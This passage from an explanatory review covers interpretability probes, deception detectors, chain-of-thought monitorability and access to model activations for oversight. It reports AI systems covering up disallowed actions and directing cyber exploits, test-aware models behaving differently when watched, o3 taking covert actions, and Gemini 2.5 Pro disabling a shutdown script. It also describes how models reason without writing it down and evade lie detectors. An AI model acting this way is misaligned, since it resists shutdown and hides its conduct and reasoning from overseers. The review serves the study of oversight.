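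Knowledge is also harder to change when it is spread across many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons before the model got the fact wrong. When they disabled the neurons that connected *One Hundred Years of Solitude* with Gabriel García Márquez, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. A small edit may therefore leave a fact in place, and a larger one may replace it with a plausible error.

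*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) combines the two approaches. It first locates the modules and directions that carry a capability, but warns that suppressing those directions doesn't guarantee that no other pathway can support it. It therefore also retrains the selected modules, using the update

$$g^\perp = (I-QQ^\top)\,g ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient for forgetting and the columns of $Q$ span the weight changes that matter most to the abilities worth keeping. The projection removes the part of the update that would damage those abilities. Measurement chooses where to act here, and training deals with what the measurement missed.

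### What took the place of measurement

Every method that skips prior measurement still requires some knowledge in advance. The table lists what each one needs and which check afterwards has been most informative.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Most informative check |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Labels for some of the data; a choice of weights to reserve | How quickly the model relearns |
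| GRAFT | A monitor that catches some of the bad behaviour | Cheating that the monitor can't detect |
| Circuit breakers | Harmful and harmless examples; a choice of layers | Attacks by people over several turns |
| Latent adversarial training | Examples of good behaviour; a limit on the disturbance | Attacks unlike those used in training |
| Concept bottleneck | A list of concepts, with labels | Whether concept scores carry other information |

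Developers don't always need to measure an internal pathway before changing it. With gradient routing during initial training, measuring first is impossible because the pathway doesn't exist yet, so developers rely on their knowledge of the data instead of a probe.

Labels can replace internal measurement only to the extent that someone can assign them from outside the model. An article's topic is clear from its text, and a held-out test can reveal a rigged program. Lies are harder to label, because the same false sentence may be a lie in one model and an honest mistake in another. To route lies to a removable module, a developer would need evidence of what the model believed, and sometimes only an internal measurement could provide it. Test awareness is hard to label for the same reason when the model never mentions it. The states that worry safety researchers most may turn out to be hard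 to label without internal measurement.

The case for measuring after the change is stronger. Every method that altered a finished model could leave the old pathway in place, and some of the models that scored best on the standard test still contained knowledge that the test had missed. Retraining and varied questions can also reveal this knowledge, so internal measurement isn't the only possible check. But internal measurement showed how the knowledge had survived, which a developer needs to know to design a better method.

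## What makes measurement hard in the largest models

Probes already monitor traffic on some large commercial models, so measuring a well-defined state at that scale is practical. Strategic deception, however, is much harder to define and label than a request for help with a cyberattack. Better software or more computing power would reduce the engineering problems, but some problems are ones of principle: even with unlimited resources, nobody could say what the correct reading would be.

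### Too few verified lies

To test a deception probe, a researcher needs cases where a model is known to have deceived someone on purpose. Verified spontaneous cases are scarce, so researchers instruct, pressure or train models to lie. Probes may then learn the features of these induced lies. Google DeepMind gives the example of a detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss real strategic deception.

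Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests lie detectors on several types of lie. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) cites its main finding, that detectors fail to generalize from one type to another. One possible reason was that the detectors had learned from lies that the tested models hadn't written. To check this, Hopkins and colleagues got open models to lie in 12 settings, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, and fine-tuned models to say whether they had just lied.

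The detectors still did much worse on new types of lie. For example, training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. There was one exception, between two lies that both involve claiming an inability: training on models that denied being able to handle ASCII art helped detect models that deliberately played bad chess. These detectors were fine-tuned models, not activation probes, but a probe trained on the same examples would face the same problem.

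The labels were also unreliable. When GPT-5 reviewed candidate lies with full information about how they arose, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the original sycophancy labels came from random variation. A hint about the user's opinion sometimes moved the model's answer towards that opinion and sometimes away from it, and the first labelling scheme counted every move towards it as sycophancy.

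Badly matched examples can mislead even more. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, tested detectors of deliberate underperformance that read only a model's text. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the test mixed several models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model. They had learned to recognize which model was writing. An activation probe could fail in the same way if its honest examples came from one model and its deceptive ones from a fine-tuned copy.

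Cooney and colleagues argue that earlier results, including the discouraging ones, are hard to interpret because it is unclear what existing test models believe. A detector that doesn't flag a false statement as a lie may be right if the model believes the statement. The best solution so far is the one they used, which is to build test models for which there is independent evidence that the model believes something contrary to what it says. They concluded from their results that existing detectors can't support high-confidence claims about when a model is lying.

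Real incidents also provide cases. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. These cases are more realistic than any a researcher can write, but investigators still have to establish what the model was doing internally, and a small number of cases gives only a rough estimate of a probe's detection rate. If a probe caught all of ten verified cases, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). To show a rate above 99% with the same confidence, it would have to catch about 300 in a row.

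Developers could pool verified incidents and keep them out of probe training. That would address the shortage of cases, but it would not resolve disagreements about which ones are lies.

### Whether "belief" and "intention" are single states

Hopkins and colleagues draw on work by Smith and colleagues (2025), who argue that much apparent deception is reflexive. A stick insect misleads observers without planning to. Similarly, a model that is unsure of its answer may switch to the user's view because of how the question was phrased. If so, the model has no intention to deceive that a sycophancy detector could find, and the detector may only learn to recognize agreement.

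Role-play also makes it hard to tell when a model is lying. Researchers often establish a model's belief by asking a neutral question, then label a contradictory answer as a lie. But a model playing a company spokesperson may represent the facts differently while it plays the part. The contradiction would then reflect a change of context, and a detector trained on such labels would learn to detect that change instead of lying.

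In another of Hopkins and colleagues' settings, a model learned from examples that the starred answer was correct. When the researchers then starred a wrong answer, the model chose it and gave reasons based on the question, without mentioning the star. The part of the computation that produced the explanation may have had no information about why the model chose that answer, even though the omission looks like concealment. In that case, a probe for "knows the real reason and hides it" would have nothing to detect. Hopkins and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals to find out.

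These examples suggest that "belief" may cover several states, such as what a model would say when asked neutrally and what its actions depend on. The two often coincide, so they are easy to confuse. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring narrower targets, such as Hollinsworth and colleagues' "knowing falsehoods", which don't require an intention to deceive.

A developer who needs the broader concept of belief could require a high AUROC and also test whether the same direction predicts the model's neutral answers and its choices in unrelated tasks, and whether changing that direction changes both. A direction that passed all these tests in a large model would be good evidence for a single belief-like state. If each test picked out a different direction, "belief" would be the wrong thing to measure. Collecting more examples under the current labels won't solve this conceptual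 problem.

Models may also use concepts that people don't have. People can't label examples of such a concept, and a natural language autoencoder can only describe it with existing words. Experts disagree about how common these concepts are and how much they matter, according to *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report based partly on 25 interviews.

### Long runs by AI agents

An agent may work for hours and process far more text than an ordinary conversation contains. Take a run of a million tokens on a model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per activation. At two bytes per number, the residual stream alone would fill

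$$10^6 \times 60 \times 8{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 960 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

Developers don't have to store every activation. They can use a probe to score each activation as the model runs, then discard the activation. If a run later looks suspicious, a developer who kept the text and the exact weights can recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences.

False alarms are harder to control. Suppose a monitor divides the run into 1,000 windows, and each harmless window has an independent chance $f$ of setting it off. The chance of at least one false alarm is

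$$1-(1-f)^{1000}.$$

With $f$ at 0.1%, the monitor would flag 63% of harmless runs. To flag only 1%, $f$ would have to be about one in 100,000, and confirming such a low rate would take roughly 300,000 harmless windows without an alarm. Neighbouring windows resemble each other, so the monitor would probably flag fewer real runs than these figures suggest. Even so, a false positive rate measured on short exchanges can be very misleading.

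A large company has enough traffic to run that test, so this is mostly an engineering problem. It is less clear how to detect a harmful plan when no single window looks suspicious. Google's cyberattack probes already missed about a quarter of attacks spread over several turns. Progress would mean publishing error rates for whole agent runs, using harmless runs of similar length for comparison.

Changes in how models store memories could make long runs harder to examine. *Loss of Oversight* warns that future systems may store memories as vectors instead of text, or keep updating their weights between sessions. A transcript would no longer be enough to recompute the activations. Continual weight updates would also make it much harder to keep up with the drift between model versions, which already affects probe thresholds.

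### Reasoning that models don't write down

Models' written reasoning has become a less dependable guide to what they are doing. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* predicted that models would become harder to monitor through that reasoning as they grew more intelligent.

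The November study looked at how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they control what they write. Unwritten reasoning improves when a model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for whether a model hides its reasoning, since a model that could do so might not.

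The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published similar evidence on 2 December, and 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the main figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. They left content out because researchers told them to, and the results don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

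Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's documentation, notes that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. It argues that OpenAI has no promising backup for reading this reasoning and doesn't use other methods that look inside the model, although the company is investing more in alternatives.

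Developers may also have reasons to accept some of this loss. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses training models on the quality of each reasoning step. This might make the models safer but their written reasoning less informative, and the brief leaves open whether that would be worthwhile.

Measuring internal states becomes more urgent as written reasoning reveals less, because those states may hold the only remaining evidence of a suspicion or plan. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 0.8% of cases, while tools that measure internal states found unwritten awareness in 6.5%. The second figure is uncertain because the tools' error rate is unknown, but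 reading the text alone would probably have missed most of these cases.

Researchers have often checked their internal readings against a model's written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues, for example, used it to confirm what their 13 test models believed. If models stop writing their reasoning down, researchers will lose this evidence just when they need to depend more on probes. Unwritten reasoning may also consist of several short-lived results in different layers, which a probe for one fixed state could miss unless someone already knew what to look for.

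Better tools can recover some of these intermediate results. The Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, estimates how small changes in an activation affect later computation and averages the estimate over many positions in text. Some positions give very noisy estimates. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group and learns to discard most of the unhelpful estimates. It still uses a single matrix for each layer, so it takes little computation to run. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, although Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary. It returns individual words, which may not be enough to identify a plan.

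A model's architecture limits how much reasoning it can do without writing it down. In an ordinary transformer with 60 layers, information can pass through at most 60 layers in sequence before the model has to write a token. A "latent reasoning" model feeds internal vectors back into itself, so after 100 rounds through 60 layers it could have done 6,000 layers of sequential work without writing a readable word. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, experts disagree about whether such models will become dominant.

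Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would have companies publish independently verified estimates of how much hidden sequential computation their models can do. The estimates would cover the most capable internal prototypes as well as released models. Outside verifiers could interview employees and receive reports from whistleblowers without seeing the models' designs. The estimates would show how much hidden reasoning a model could do, and so how urgently its developer needs internal measurements, but not what reasoning the model actually does.

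### Getting access to activations

Outside evaluators usually depend on companies to grant access voluntarily, and many tests use only a model's text. Apollo Research notes that the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act already counts activations, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for companies' own evaluators. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get the same access as internal teams unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from this rule, but companies' own tests support its argument.

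When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. Google DeepMind reports that Anthropic's researchers found the model had become better at recognizing tests. When they subtracted a test-awareness vector from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Steering can cause misbehaviour as well as reveal it, so the comparison needs control vectors of the same size. Still, an evaluator with only the model's text couldn't have run this experiment and might have accepted the 0%.

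Some useful experiments require access to a model's written reasoning. In work with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing signs of test awareness raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Companies have reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access to a model's internals. Activations can expose trade secrets, and an outsider who could steer a model might be able to switch off its safeguards. Apollo Research suggests working in isolated environments but leaves the technical details to later research. The software that serves commercial models also isn't designed for measuring activations. It spreads each model over many processors and normally discards most intermediate values as soon as it has used them. Companies that run probes in production have solved a small part of this problem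 by exporting a score instead of the activation.

Even researchers at the company that developed a model may find white-box methods too demanding. When Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, they started with the model's written reasoning because white-box methods took substantial resources to apply to such a large model. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team sensibly stopped there, but this approach depends on the written reasoning being informative.

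Open models give outsiders more freedom. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a month-long contest in July 2026 in which 19 teams built lie detectors, with a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench. EleutherAI argues that scientific work on deception needs models that are open enough to study and small enough to run on reasonable resources. But results from these models may not carry over to the most advanced ones. It would be more convincing if an outside group reproduced a developer's internal readings on a new frontier model before its release, and there is no known obstacle in principle to doing so.

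Apollo Research also argues that signals in a model's activations are harder to suppress through training than signals in its outputs. But models can still learn to evade internal readings, as Cundy and Gleave found with their lie detectors. Developers could trust a reading more if it stayed accurate under independent adversarial testing.

### Where three leading institutions stand

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its turn to practical problems and recommended judging methods on proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for a larger goal. It had spent much of 2024 improving how closely sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful, and the team learned far more from tests on practical tasks.

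In the discussion that followed, one critic objected that major scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, and that few researchers could have predicted their uses. The team accepts that some people should do research driven by curiosity but thinks too many already prefer it.

Anthropic's priorities moved in a similar direction, but for a more urgent reason. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the interpretability team was concentrating on misalignment that models don't put into words and on the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic science. This is compatible with Google DeepMind's recommendation to use elaborate methods only when simpler ones fail, because Anthropic expects one of the simplest, reading what the model writes, to fail more often.

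UK AISI is more cautious about whether internal methods are ready. Its May 2026 report found that current oversight largely works on today's systems but relies on properties that are likely to erode, and identified more than twenty ways they could. It called white-box methods a promising backstop that can't yet make up for losses elsewhere. Simple probes were entering use, while more advanced tools remained experimental. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of these properties were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

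None of these institutions is relying on a complete account of how a large model works. The podcast host Robert Wiblin writes in his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. If developers needed that understanding before redesigning any pathway, they might never start. A validated reading of one narrow state is a much more realistic requirement, though even that is not yet possible for intentions and unwritten plans.
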